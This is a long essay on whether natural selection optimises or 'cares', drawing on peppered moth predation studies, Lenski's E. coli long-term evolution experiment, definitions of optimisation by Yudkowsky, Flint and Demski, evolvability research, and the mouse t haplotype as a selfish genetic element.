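The birds in the wood are based on a real case. Most peppered moths in Britain were once pale with black specks, but during the nineteenth century an almost black form, *carbonaria*, spread through the industrial districts. In 1924 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated that dark moths must have had a selective advantage of about 30 per cent if they went from 1 per cent of the population around Manchester in 1848 to 99 per cent in 1898. Soot had killed the lichens and blackened the trees, and the usual explanation was that birds now found the pale moths first. In the real species the dark allele is dominant, so one copy makes a moth dark, whereas Sotala's moths with one copy are intermediate.

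For decades nobody had good evidence that birds were responsible. Kettlewell (1955), in *Selection Experiments on Industrial Melanism in the Lepidoptera*, wrote that in more than 25 years of asking he had not found one person in Britain who had seen a bird take a moth resting on a matching background. In 1953 he released 630 male moths, each marked with a dot of paint on its underside, in a smoke-polluted wood near Birmingham. He placed them on trunks and branches by day, and at night tried to catch the survivors with lamps and with traps baited with unmated females. He recaptured 27.5 per cent of the 447 dark moths, 17.4 per cent of the 46 partly dark ones and 13.0 per cent of the 137 pale ones.

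Recapture rates could differ for other reasons, and Kettlewell checked several. Dark moths might have been more attracted to lamps, but lamps and baited traps caught the two forms in nearly the same proportions. Pale moths might have flown farther away, but traps at least 200 yards from the release area caught no larger share of them than traps at its edge. Pale moths might also have died sooner, but the two forms had similar lifespans in the laboratory. He and his helpers also watched through field glasses as a robin and a hedge sparrow took moths off the trunks. On one oak, the robin ate three pale moths and a dark one and left two better-hidden dark moths alone.

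He then did the experiment in an unpolluted wood. *Darwin's Missing Evidence*, his popular account in Scientific American, reports that he released 488 dark and 496 light moths there and recaptured 34 of the dark (about 7 per cent) and 62 of the light (12.5 per cent). The advantage had reversed with the colour of the bark, which is hard to explain if dark moths were hardier everywhere.

Later critics found weaknesses in Kettlewell's experiments. He had put moths on tree trunks, where some biologists doubted that they normally rest, and had released so many in a small area that birds may have hunted them unusually hard. Some of his moths came from laboratory stock. By the late 1990s many biologists doubted the story, and one popular book accused Kettlewell of fraud. *Selective bird predation on the peppered moth* (Cook, Grant and colleagues, 2012) describes that accusation as groundless.

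Michael Majerus, a Cambridge geneticist who had raised some of these criticisms, ran an experiment from 2002 to 2007 to address them. He released 4,864 moths in a one-hectare garden near Cambridge. Each night he put one moth into each of 12 netting sleeves around randomly chosen branches, let the moths settle, and removed the sleeves before dawn. Four hours after sunrise he counted the moths still in place. He released fewer than ten per hectare per night on average, and he matched the proportion of dark moths to the previous year's local catch. The air was clean by then, so he expected birds to eat a larger share of the dark moths than of the pale ones.

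Birds ate a larger share of the dark moths than of the pale ones. The yearly figures in Cook and colleagues add up to 963 pale moths eaten out of 4,522 (21 per cent) and 100 dark moths out of 342 (29 per cent). Allowing for differences between years, they estimate that a dark moth's chance of surviving a day was 91 per cent of a pale one's (95 per cent confidence interval 84 to 97 per cent). Adult moths live for several days, so this difference would be enough to account for the dark form's local decline from 12 per cent of moths in 2001 to 1 per cent in 2007. Majerus also recorded where 135 wild moths were resting and found 35 per cent of them on trunks, so Kettlewell's choice of trunks had not been so unnatural.

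Majerus died in 2009 before publishing his results, and Cook and colleagues worked from his slides. Majerus counted every missing moth as eaten, although he had seen birds take only about a quarter of those that disappeared. Some of the others could have flown away, but peppered moths rarely fly by day unless disturbed. The experiment also used only one garden and, by the end, few dark moths. Its result still agrees with Kettlewell's and with the decline of dark moths across Britain. The biologist Jerry Coyne, who calls himself a "notorious critic" of Kettlewell's experiments, titled his 2012 post about the new results *The peppered moth story is solid*.

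### What the breeder can do when selection fails

Sotala's breeder and the real birds both change the colour of a moth population by removing some of its members. They differ when something goes wrong. Suppose a disease that attacks only light moths gets into the shed. The breeder can buy more light moths from a dealer, move the healthy ones to another shed or ask a vet for help. He knows what he wants the moths to look like, and if choosing the parents doesn't work, he can try something else.

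If the same disease reaches the wood, dark moths will leave more young than light ones and the population will darken. The birds will not compensate by sparing light moths. The breeder could also make up for a missing allele by buying moths that carried it, but the birds could not. Cook and colleagues cite genetic evidence that the dark form's spread in Britain goes back to a single mutation. Until that mutation occurred, the surviving pale moths would still have had pale young, however many the birds ate on sooty trees.

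The birds have an aim, or something like one, but it is to get food. Before he went to the woods, Kettlewell released moths into an aviary with a pair of great tits. The tits ignored the moths for two hours. Once they had learned that peppered moths were edible, they searched every trunk so eagerly that they ate nearly all the moths, camouflaged or not, and he had to add other insects to distract them. In a later trial with 17 moths, the tits had eaten all eight conspicuous ones after 40 minutes, but only four of the nine that matched their background. By the last check they had also eaten the other five, which a breeder who wanted well-camouflaged moths would have kept.

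The birds in the wood have minds, but none of them has an aim about moth colour. A person could also change the moths' colour without caring about it. For example, a keeper might breed from whichever moths she finds by torchlight. If light moths are easier to see, her stock will get lighter, but she will not mind if it later gets darker, and may not even notice. Like the birds, she picks out light moths, but unlike Sotala's breeder, she has no preference for them.

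### Is fitness what selection favours?

Sotala thinks it is a mistake to treat fitness as the counterpart, in the wood, of the breeder's preference. His essay criticizes an argument about artificial intelligence that starts from the premise that evolution "optimized" humans for inclusive fitness, which he considers loose shorthand. In his example, the light allele goes from 120 copies to 5,400, a fitness of 45, and the dark allele from 80 copies to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5. The breeder was trying to produce light moths, and the two fitness values measure how strongly he favoured them, so Sotala thinks it would be odd to say that the breeder was trying to produce fit ones.

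If a fussier breeder lets all the light moths breed, but only half of the intermediate ones and none of the dark, the fitnesses of the light and dark alleles become 40 and 15, and the frequency of the light allele rises from 0.6 to 0.8. His aim is the same as before, but he selects more strictly, so the ratio between the fitnesses rises from about 1.4 to 2.7. The paper *Concepts of fitness and selection* similarly argues that fitness measures the intensity of selection under all four definitions it examines, including inclusive fitness. This, it argues, is why one can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

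Sotala then replaces the breeder with birds. The equations stay the same, so he concludes that natural selection was not optimising the moths for fitness either, but for dark colour when the trees were sooty and light colour when the air cleared, or more abstractly for a colour that suited their surroundings. He also points out that a population's average fitness can rise both when light moths spread and when dark ones do, so "increasing fitness" can describe opposite changes. In some cases selection even lowers average fitness.

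A commenter on the essay accepts most of these facts but denies that what holds for the breeder also holds for the birds. The breeder could choose a colour at random and then arrange for moths of that colour to breed most. In the wild, the surroundings determine which colour does better. Light and dark moths do not alternate at random, since each becomes more common when it survives and reproduces better. The commenter therefore finds it reasonable to say that survival and reproduction are closer to what natural selection optimises than any particular colour is.

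The commenter is right that the same equation can describe processes with different aims, or with none. Price's equation also applies to the leaking roof, though the leak was not optimising for light moths. So even if colour is the target in the shed, the matching arithmetic cannot show that it is the target in the wood.

It is less clear that reproduction is the target instead. Whichever colour spreads, in the wood or in the shed, its alleles are the ones that reproduced more. If the breeder comes to prefer dark moths, dark alleles will reproduce more, and someone who had only a record of the alleles could say that the shed favours reproduction whatever the colour. The breeder's taste is a better explanation, and we can find out about it without counting offspring. In the wood, we can replace "fitness" with the bark and the birds' eyesight and appetite, and predict from these which colour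 will spread. But they explain only this case. If a fungus replaced the birds as the main killer, camouflage would stop mattering, but it would still be true that selection favours reproduction, because that statement leaves out the cause and so applies to every case.

The commenter also compares selection with AlphaGo, the program that learned to play the board game Go. A tactic that wins games early in training may lose them later, once opponents have learned to answer it, but the objective is always to win. Likewise, the commenter argues, a reversal in the favoured colour would not show that selection has no constant objective. Sotala answers that selection favouring a trait and then its opposite is more like AlphaGo's trainers starting to reward the program for losing.

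The commenter has the stronger argument, because a moth can change colour for the same reason a player changes tactics. But AlphaGo's programmers could have rewarded something else, such as long games, and the breeder could have preferred dark moths. Natural selection could not favour alleles that leave fewer copies, because the alleles it favours are by definition those that leave more. So saying that selection favours reproduction is very different from saying that the breeder favours light moths, which is a fact about him that might have been otherwise.

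### A cause or a running total

Selection may not do anything at all. *Evolution is an observation, not a process*, a forum post, uses a dialogue to argue that evolution is "just selection bias". On this view, we see organisms that look built to survive because the others are gone, and nothing pushed them in that direction. The more sceptical speaker asks which species evolution has made most successful. There are about 8 billion humans, over 30 billion chickens and some 20 quadrillion ants, though the ants belong to thousands of species. The other speaker can't find a satisfactory measure of success, and the sceptic takes this as a sign that evolution has no objective.

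The counting argument fails because selection works within each breeding population, as Yudkowsky's foxes and rabbits illustrated. Within one wood, it is clear enough whether light or dark moths are gaining. "Selection bias" better describes one morning in Majerus's garden, when the survivors were a biased sample of the moths he had put out. But unlike a survey sample, the surviving moths breed, so their young start out with the bias and the next round of deaths adds to it. Commenters on the post objected that natural selection is as active a force as gravity, and a reply that appears to come from the author concedes the point.

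Philosophers have a more careful version of the dispute. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), Elliott Sober compared selection to a force in Newton's physics. On his account, selection, mutation, migration and drift each push on a population, and their combined effect is the change we see. Matthen and Ariew (2002), in *Two Ways of Thinking about Fitness and Natural Selection*, reject the comparison. They distinguish two things biologists call fitness. "Vernacular fitness" is an organism's overall competitive advantage, the sense in which a well-hidden moth is fitter than a conspicuous one. "Predictive fitness" is the expected rate at which a type will increase, the number used in the equations. They argue that predictive fitness doesn't cause evolution, just as the expected return on an investment doesn't cause the investment to grow.

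Matthen and Ariew illustrate this with a savings account. Someone puts $100 into a fund that grows at 6 per cent a year and $100 into one that grows at 2 per cent. At first the whole account grows at 4 per cent. After forty years the funds hold about $1,029 and $221, and the account grows at nearly 5.3 per cent. The average rate has risen because the faster fund now holds most of the money, though nobody has moved any between the funds. Fitter types come to dominate a population in the same way, and Matthen and Ariew say that selection is the total effect of growth at different rates. They define it by a theorem about such growth and mention Price's equation as an alternative.

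Matthen and Ariew deny that we can generally say how much selection and drift each contributed to a particular history, as we should be able to if they were separate forces. Four tosses of a fair coin may give two heads or four. Four is less likely, but both results have the same explanation, the same coin tossed in the same way, and chance did not act more strongly to produce four heads. Similarly, in 2006 birds ate 6 of Majerus's 34 dark moths and 145 of his 774 pale ones, so the dark moths did very slightly better that year, although the pale moths did better in most other years. Sober's view implies that we should ask how strongly drift opposed selection in 2006. On Matthen and Ariew's view, the birds hunted as they did in other years, and there is no further fact about how much drift contributed.

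They compare natural selection to a pan of water coming to the boil. The water heats up steadily, but only because of countless molecular collisions, some of which carry energy the wrong way. Similarly, they say, a population growing better camouflaged is a trend in births and deaths, and the earlier stages of that trend do not produce the later ones. They accept that facts about populations can be causes in a weaker sense, by making outcomes more or less probable.

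Defenders of a causal view can begin from that concession, since it is natural to call one thing a cause of another if changing the first reliably changes the second. Kettlewell's two woods come close to such a test. Dark moths survived better in the wood with dark bark, and light moths survived better in the wood with pale bark. If we could paint every moth the same colour, birds would take both forms equally, and predation would no longer shift their frequencies. We also say that a thermostat's bent strip starts the boiler, even though the strip is made of many molecules. In *Reconceptualising Evolution by Natural Selection*, Bourrat (2015) uses methods from causal modelling to argue that selection is best understood as a causal process that results from differences between individuals.

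Some of the disagreement depends on what we take fitness to be. If $w$ in Price's equation is the actual number of offspring, then its covariance with colour is, given how the alleles are passed on, just the change in frequency calculated another way, so it does not cause that change. But if fitness is the expected number, a difference in fitness can exist before any moth dies, and chance can stop it from having its usual effect, as in 2006, so it could be a cause. Matthen and Ariew reply that even then, explaining why a type is expected to increase is the same task as explaining why it does. This seems right about explanation, since both explanations would mention the bark and the birds. But it is compatible with the bark, the birds and the differences between moths causing the change, and someone who means only this by "selection" can call selection a cause.

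The two views differ on what might do the caring. If selection is a running total, it can no more care about reproduction than the savings account can care about the faster fund. The moths and the birds could care about other things. Kettlewell reports that moths tend to settle where they contrast least with the bark, and the birds look for food, but none of them cares which allele becomes more common next year. "Selection cares about reproduction" can then only describe a trend.

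On the causal view, natural selection makes some outcomes likelier than others. It may even correct itself to some extent, since light moths came back once the soot had gone. But causing an outcome is not enough for caring about it, because soot also helped cause the spread of dark moths, and soot has no preferences.

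## Bacteria in twelve flasks, and selection as an optimisation process

Many people call natural selection an optimiser because it repeatedly turns poor designs into good ones. The peppered moth is a weak test of that claim, since the population only went from mostly pale to mostly dark and back. An experiment on bacteria, running since 1988, is a better test.

### Twelve flasks

The biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single strain and gave each its own flask. A flask holds 10 millilitres of water with some salts and a little glucose. Every day someone moves a hundredth of the liquid into fresh medium. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold until the glucose runs out, then stop growing until the next transfer. That is $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ doublings, or generations, a day, and each flask ends the day with about 500 million cells.

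Nobody chooses which bacteria to keep, because the pipette takes up cells at random. A mutant becomes more common only if it leaves more descendants than its neighbours. People built the surroundings, but the bacteria undergo natural selection, like the moths in the wood, rather than selection by a person, like the moths in the breeder's shed.

Every 500 generations, or 75 days, the researchers freeze a sample of each population. The frozen cells survive, so they can later thaw an ancestor and make it compete with its descendants. Fitness in this experiment means growth rate relative to a competitor in the same flask. Suppose an evolved strain and the ancestor start in equal numbers, and in one day the evolved strain multiplies 150-fold and the ancestor 50-fold. The evolved strain has doubled about 7.23 times and the ancestor about 5.64 times, so the evolved strain's fitness is 7.23 / 5.64,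 or about 1.28.

Lenski kept glucose scarce partly so that one such number would be enough, as he explains in *Revisiting the Design of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli*. In a richer medium, bacteria can live on one another's waste products, and a strain may then do well when it is rare and badly when it is common. Some of this happened anyway, but the effects are usually small compared with the overall gains.

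Lenski originally planned for 2,000 generations. Michigan State University's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025) reports that the experiment moved to Texas in 2022 and returned to Michigan in 2025 under Jeffrey Barrick, who had once worked in Lenski's laboratory. *Return of the coli* (2025), on the experiment's website, says that the count restarted at 82,000 generations on 10 September 2025 and that by late November the team had frozen the samples for generation 82,500. If nothing has interrupted the transfers since, the bacteria passed 84,000 generations in July 2026. When the experiment reached 80,000 generations, Barrick Lab's *80,000 Generations* listed one of the twelve populations as 2,500 generations behind and another as 500 behind, because of past contamination.

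### Improvement without a visible ceiling

Biologists often assume that organisms in unchanging surroundings must eventually run out of ways to improve. Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski tested this in *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations* (2013), which followed the flasks for 50,000 generations. They fitted two curves to the average fitness $w$, measured against the ancestor, after $t$ generations. One was a hyperbola:

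$$w = 1 + \frac{0.7007\,t}{t + 4431}$$

As $t$ grows, the fraction approaches 0.7007, so on this curve fitness can never exceed about 1.70. The other was a power law:

$$w = (0.00515\,t + 1)^{0.0950}$$

This curve also flattens, but it has no upper limit. It gives a fitness of 1.26 after 2,000 generations and 1.72 after 60,000. Both curves fitted the measurements well, but the power law fitted better. Even its forecasts for millions of generations ahead are not absurd, since some bacteria already grow at the predicted rates in ideal conditions.

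In *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015) then checked both curves against another 10,000 generations. They ran more than 1,100 competitions with samples from nine of the populations and compared the average gains with the forecasts.

| Generations | Hyperbola | Power law | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 to 50,000 | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
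| 50,000 to 60,000 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 40,000 to 60,000 | 1.3% | 3.9% | 5.1% |

The hyperbola predicted much too little improvement. The power law came closer, but over the full 20,000 generations the bacteria improved slightly more than it predicted, by a margin that just reached statistical significance. Average fitness rose in all nine populations over both intervals.

The reason the improvement slows is less certain. Wiser and his co-authors built a model that produces a power law. In it, a helpful mutation helps less in a strain that is already fit, and lineages with different helpful mutations compete. But *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) shows that a slowing curve alone does little to distinguish such a model from its rivals, including some in which mutations do not directly affect each other's benefits.

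### A food that eleven populations have never used

The medium also contains citrate, which helps the bacteria take up iron. Citrate could also be food, and there is far more of it than glucose, but *E. coli* normally cannot live on it where there is oxygen. Lenski recalls wondering at the start whether the bacteria would evolve the ability to use it. He thought this might be either impossible or so easy that all twelve populations would soon do it.

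In 2003, after about 31,000 generations, one flask turned cloudy. Some of its bacteria were eating citrate, and the population grew to several times its former size. The bacteria in the other eleven flasks have not started eating citrate.

*Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (Blount, Barrick and colleagues, 2012) later identified the mutation responsible, a copying error that duplicated a stretch of DNA nearly 3,000 letters long. The stretch included a gene for a protein that carries citrate into the cell. This gene is normally inactive when oxygen is present, but the duplication put one copy behind a genetic switch that is active in those conditions. To test this, the researchers built the new arrangement into a relative that could not use citrate. The altered bacteria could use it, but only weakly. After the glucose ran out, they needed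 more than 60 hours to start growing on citrate, and in the experiment they would have had less than a day. They still had a 1 per cent advantage in competition. Citrate users became common only after they had acquired more copies of the new arrangement, which let them switch quickly from glucose to citrate.

This may have been a very rare accident that could have happened at any time, or it may have been possible only in bacteria that had already changed in other ways. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, tested the two possibilities by thawing bacteria from different dates and letting them evolve again. If the accident was equally likely at any time, old and recent bacteria should have produced new citrate users equally often, but they did not. The replays used 270 clones, each descended from a single cell, and produced 17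 new citrate users. These came from 13 clones, all from generation 20,000 or later.

The original ancestor produced no citrate users in 8.4 trillion cells, which sets an upper limit on how often it can make the change. If the chance per cell is $\mu$, the chance of seeing no citrate user in $N$ cells is $(1-\mu)^N \approx e^{-\mu N}$. This falls to 5 per cent when $\mu N$ is about 3, so with $N = 8.4 \times 10^{12}$, $\mu$ is unlikely to be above roughly $3.6 \times 10^{-13}$.

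By generation 20,000 the population had split into three coexisting branches. In the branch that later gave rise to the citrate users, 8 of the 37 clones tested produced new citrate users, compared with only 2 of 55 and 2 of 97 in the other two. Blount and colleagues infer that at least two earlier mutations had made citrate use more likely to evolve, one before the branches separated and one in the successful branch. When they inserted many copies of the finished arrangement into the ancestor, it grew on citrate, but poorly, which suggests that the earlier mutations made the arrangement work better.

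Some microbiologists think the wait was due more to the conditions in the flasks than to the bacteria. In their letter *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (2025), Scott Minnich and Carolyn Hovde dispute the impression that the change depended on a special history. They belonged to a group that used similar media to select directly for growth on citrate, and obtained 46 independent citrate users in as few as 12 to 100 generations. This result is good evidence that *E. coli* can acquire the ability quickly under strong selection for it, but it does not explain why late clones outdid early ones in the replays.

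*Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) offers a way to combine these findings, arguing that citrate use depended on the bacteria keeping their potential to evolve it until competition had eased. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* describes how mutations with large benefits were common in roughly the first 2,000 generations. A weak citrate user with a 1 per cent advantage would probably have lost to bacteria carrying those mutations, however valuable its descendants might have become.

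### How many bits is a faster bacterium?

The bacteria have improved a great deal, and there is a proposal for measuring how much optimisation that took. Yudkowsky, who compared selection to a blind idiot god, set it out in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). List the possible outcomes, rank them from worst to best, and find what share rank at least as high as the outcome that occurred. Then

$$\text{optimisation in bits} = -\log_2(\text{share ranked at least as high})$$

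A result in the top half scores 1 bit, and each further halving of that fraction adds another bit. A result in the top 1 in 1,024 scores 10 bits, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$.

The score depends on what counts as a possible outcome. One of the twelve populations acquired the ability to eat citrate. If the possible outcomes are the twelve populations' histories, the successful one scores $\log_2 12$, or 3.6 bits. If they are the results of a single division of an ancestral cell, the chance of a citrate user is below $3.6 \times 10^{-13}$, so the same ability scores at least 41 bits.

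The choice of ranking makes an even bigger difference. Suppose a biologist ranks 1,024 strains by how fast they grow on glucose, and a strain from generation 60,000 comes top. It scores 10 bits. If she then ranks the same strains by how small their cells are, that strain might well come last and score zero, because the populations evolved larger cells than their ancestor's. As an extreme case, someone can take any shuffled pack of cards and invent a ranking that puts its exact order first, which gives the shuffle a score of about 226 bits.

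In Yudkowsky's definition, the ranking is some agent's order of preference. That works for a person building a house, because we can ask her what she wanted. With natural selection, the biologist supplies the ranking, so a high score cannot show that selection prefers anything. The biologists' usual ranking also leaves out the most famous population, the citrate users. Lenski and colleagues excluded them from the 60,000-generation test because the standard competitions do not work for them.

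There is a good reply to the playing-card comparison, however. Nobody names the winning order before the shuffle, but Lenski's team chose growth in competition as their measure before the bacteria evolved, and it rose in flask after flask. Selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, but this did not guarantee the rise, because it means only that each successful strain beats the strains around it at the time. As in rock, paper, scissors, a strain could beat its parent and lose to its own offspring, yet the offspring could lose to the original ancestor. The bacteria would then keep repeating the same cycle, and each step would still count as selection.

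Lenski and a colleague ran hundreds of competitions among 21 samples from one population and found no significant sign of such circles. So there seems to be a single scale on which later bacteria tend to stand higher than earlier ones. The observer chooses the scale, but the competitions are evidence that the bacteria in the flasks can be ranked on it. This, more than any number of bits, makes it reasonable to call selection in the flasks an optimisation process.

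Fitness does not always rise. *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli* describes an experiment in which citrate-using bacteria evolved for another 2,500 generations, some on the usual medium and some on citrate alone. Several of the resulting populations and clones appeared to have become less fit.

### The bottle cap and the ball

Daniel Filan, an artificial intelligence researcher, objected that some definitions of optimisation would count a bottle cap as an optimiser. Suppose a bottle contains ten molecules of water, and that without the cap each would be as likely to be outside as inside. All ten would then be inside by chance once in 1,024 times. A cap that just sits on the bottle therefore achieves 10 bits on a ranking that puts "all inside" first, as many as the bacteria in the example above.

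Alex Flint avoids this result by looking at how a system responds to disturbance. Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from any of a broad range of starting states, its "basin of attraction", into a much smaller set of target states, and continues to do so when disturbed. He gives the example of a computer program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with a guess $x$, calculates the error $(x^2 - 2)^2$, and repeatedly adjusts $x$ a little in whichever direction makes the error smaller. If someone changes the current guess to 3 while the program is running, it still finishes with the same answer. Moving billiard balls do not recover in this way, and if someone nudges one, they come to rest in a different arrangement.

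The bottle cap fails this test. Water that is already inside stays inside, so there are no fewer target states than starting states, and a molecule placed outside does not tend to go back in.

The flasks pass Flint's test. The starting states include any strain that can live in the medium, and the target is a population that grows fast there. If the power law holds, there is no final state, but Flint allows for this. One of his examples is a person trying to make money, whose bank balance has no upper limit. Selection can also make up for some disturbances. Before the long experiment, Lenski ran one for 400 generations in which resistance to a virus had reduced the growth of some populations, and he measured how far later mutations made up for the loss. When the long experiment is contaminated, the researchers fix it by restarting from frozen samples, so those recoveries are not the same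 kind of evidence.

But a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl also passes. It can start anywhere on the sides and ends up in one small region, and if someone pushes it off course, it rolls back. Flint accepts this and treats optimisation as a matter of degree. A wall across the slope would stop the ball, but a robot trying to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over the wall, so the ball and robot together can withstand more kinds of disturbance than the ball alone.

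Selection in the flasks falls between the two. Many different mutations can speed up growth, so if one is blocked, others remain available. But if every available mutation would make the bacteria worse, they are stuck, like the backwards retina, unless one of those mutations happens to spread by luck.

So selection, like the ball, tends towards a result and corrects deviations to some extent, but it does both more strongly. The thermostat also had these two marks of caring. Flint similarly counts trees as optimising systems, while setting aside whether optimisation needs any intention.

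Filan's second objection concerns the liver. People who lose their livers stop earning money, so a liver makes a high bank balance more likely, but it would be absurd to say that a liver is trying to get rich. Flint replies that the person and the economy together form an optimising system, and that asking which part of such a system does the optimising is often a mistake, like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. That reply raises a difficulty for anyone who thinks selection cares. The flask contains glucose, citrate and cells, and people bring a pipette once a day. None of these is natural selection. If the whole arrangement optimises and no part of it is the optimiser, then "selection" names something that happens in the flask, and we still haven't identified anything there that could care.

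### Trying things out and steering

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski argues that "optimisation" covers two quite different activities. A selection process produces many candidates, gets feedback on each, and keeps the better ones. A control process has only one attempt and must steer. His example is a heat-seeking missile, which uses sensor readings to adjust its course but cannot fly a thousand routes and choose the best. To judge how well it did, we have to choose a set of flights that never happened and compare its actual flight with them.

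Thermostats are controllers in this sense. Bottle caps are not, since they have no sensors and nothing to adjust. Natural selection is a process that tries things out. Each mutant in a flask is a candidate, and the feedback is how many descendants it leaves. Selection can find new means where a thermostat cannot, because a thermostat has only one response, while a flask of 500 million cells contains many slightly different ones. In one population, a chance duplication gave the bacteria a new food.

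Demski notes that natural selection is an awkward example of his own category. A typical search on a computer can try millions of bad answers without harm, because only the final answer matters. Evolution's candidates are living things, and a lineage that dies out during the trials is gone. Lenski's laboratory illustrates the contrast, because the researchers can use the freezer to return to generation 20,000 and start again, which the bacteria cannot do themselves.

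A chess program also tries things out, but it evaluates thousands of moves in a model of the game before playing one. The mother whose son had pneumonia did something similar when she thought about going back to the doctor before she went. Selection has no such model, so it can test a mutation only in a real bacterium that has it.

The essay *Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive* makes nearly the same distinction. Something that is very good at reaching an outcome may be guided by predictions, like a hacker breaking into a computer, or shaped by past selection, like bacteria that become resistant to an antibiotic. The essay warns that people tend to see intention in both. It also points out that behaviour shaped by selection often fails in unfamiliar conditions, where someone with a goal and a good understanding of the situation would adapt. One commenter asks whether prediction is itself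 a kind of selection among ideas. That may be right, but it would still matter a great deal whether the selection eliminates ideas or animals.

### Could the bacteria have prepared?

For more than 30,000 generations, the bacteria in all twelve flasks competed for a little glucose while surrounded by citrate they could not eat. Unlike selection, a person who wanted the bacteria to multiply and had read the recipe for the medium would have started work on citrate on the first day. She would have kept any mutation that brought the bacteria closer to using it, even one that slowed growth for a while.

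By generation 20,000, one population contained bacteria with mutations that made citrate use more likely to evolve, more than 10,000 generations before any cell used citrate. These mutations cannot have spread because of what they would later make possible, even though the order of events looks like planning. Citrate use did not yet exist, so it could not affect how many descendants any cell left. The mutations must have helped in some other way, spread alongside mutations that did, or spread by chance. Two branches of the population also had some of this potential but never evolved citrate use.

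Mutations also do not appear because they are about to be needed. In 1943 Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück grew many separate cultures of *E. coli* and then exposed them to a virus. Most cultures had few or no resistant cells, and a handful had very many. This is what we would expect if resistance arises by chance while the cultures are growing, because a mutation that happens early leaves many descendants. If contact with the virus had caused resistance, every culture should have contained a similar number of resistant cells.

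Defining natural selection as a process with no end in view would make it lack foresight by definition, but would leave open whether the process in the flasks fits that definition. Some biologists have argued that evolution does something that at least resembles looking ahead.

Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry make the best case for this in *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016). Learning theory explains how a system that improves in small steps, using feedback on past cases, can do well on new ones. Watson and Szathmáry argue that evolution can do this too, because selection acts on how organisms develop as well as on their finished traits, and development affects which new variants are likely to appear. Suppose that over many changes of climate, animals have sometimes done best with four long legs and sometimes with four short ones, but never with legs of different lengths. Selection may then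 favour genes that make all four legs grow together. If medium-length legs work best in a new climate, a single mutation can change all four, so the animals can adapt quickly to conditions that none of their ancestors experienced.

Kostas Kouvaris and colleagues tested the idea with computer simulations in *How Evolution Learns to Generalise* (2017). They let networks of interacting genes evolve in a series of environments that differed in detail but shared an underlying pattern. Some networks came to produce only the forms that had succeeded before. Others could also produce new forms that followed the same pattern and suited new environments. Adding noise to the environments or penalising connections between genes made networks more likely to generalise in this way. Similar measures stop machine-learning systems from memorising their examples. The model is much simpler than any animal,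 but it shows that selection based only on present success can produce organisms that are good at evolving, a property called evolvability.

The flasks also contain evidence of evolvability. In several populations a DNA repair gene broke, so those bacteria mutate much faster. Wiser and his co-authors predicted that these populations would improve faster than the others, and they did. *Second-Order Selection for Evolvability* (2011), by Robert Woods, Barrick and colleagues, compared two lineages that shared a flask at generation 500. The lineage that later died out was fitter at that point. But when the researchers repeatedly restarted evolution from frozen members of each, the surviving lineage ended up fitter on average, because it had more to gain from later mutations.

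The trailing lineage won only because it realised its potential in time. If the leading lineage had eliminated it at generation 600, that potential would have made no difference. The broken repair genes also spread only after they had led to a success. A cell with a broken repair gene mutates faster, so it is more likely to produce a helpful mutation, and when it does, the broken gene spreads with that mutation.

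The usual reply to Watson and Szathmáry is that evolution, even when it learns, generalises from the past, and so is ready for the future only where the future resembles it. This is true, and it fits the flasks, where selection had never rewarded the bacteria for eating citrate and so there was nothing to generalise from. But it doesn't show that evolution lacks foresight, because people also learn about the future from the past. We still credit the mother with foresight when she expects a second antibiotic to work because other children have recovered on antibiotics.

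The difference shows up when there is news about the future. Suppose Barrick announces that from generation 90,000 the medium will contain citrate and no glucose. His students could start breeding better citrate users in a spare flask at once, although nothing like this has happened in the experiment before. The announcement would have no effect on the bacteria in the twelve flasks, and when the glucose disappeared, eleven of the populations would probably die out. If the medium had instead alternated between glucose and citrate for thousands of generations, surviving bacteria might well keep the means of using both, even if Barrick had promised never to change the medium again.

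## A mouse gene that spreads while embryos die

When a bacterium in one of Lenski's flasks divides, both new cells get all its genes, so an allele there does well only if the cells carrying it do well. A mouse gives each pup only one of its two copies of each gene, normally with even odds. An allele that raises its own odds of being passed on can spread even if it harms the mice that carry it. Biologists call such alleles selfish genetic elements. The best-known example is the *t* haplotype of the house mouse, discovered in 1927. A haplotype is a group of neighbouring alleles that animals inherit together, and this one takes up about a third of the mouse's chromosome 17.

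### Poison and antidote

A male with one *t* chromosome and one ordinary chromosome makes equal numbers of sperm carrying each. Yet about 90 per cent of his pups typically inherit *t*, and in some cases 99 per cent do. Females with one *t* chromosome pass it to half their pups, as usual.

Friocourt, Perrin and colleagues (2023), in *Bypassing Mendel's First Law*, explain how this happens. Narrow bridges connect a male's developing sperm cells, and most of what one cell makes spreads to its neighbours. At least four genes on the *t* chromosome make products that reach all the cells and overstimulate an enzyme that controls the sperm's tail. An affected sperm thrashes but makes little headway. The *t* chromosome also has a gene for an altered form of the enzyme, which counteracts the effect but stays in the cell that made it, so it protects only the *t* sperm. According to *The Nucleoside Diphosphate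 Kinase Gene Nme3 Acts as Quantitative Trait Locus*, the *t* sperm outdo the + sperm from the same male but swim no better than the sperm of a male without *t*.

A chromosome with the poison genes but not the antidote would disable the sperm that carried it. Paired chromosomes normally swap segments, which would soon separate the poison genes from the antidote, but several long segments of the *t* chromosome are reversed, which largely prevents swapping. The lack of swapping also lets harmful mutations build up, because swapping is one way a lineage of chromosomes loses them. *Complex History and Differentiation Patterns of the t-Haplotype, a Mouse Meiotic Driver* (Kelemen and Vicoso, 2017) reports an excess of protein-changing mutations on *t*, especially in regions that had not swapped recently.

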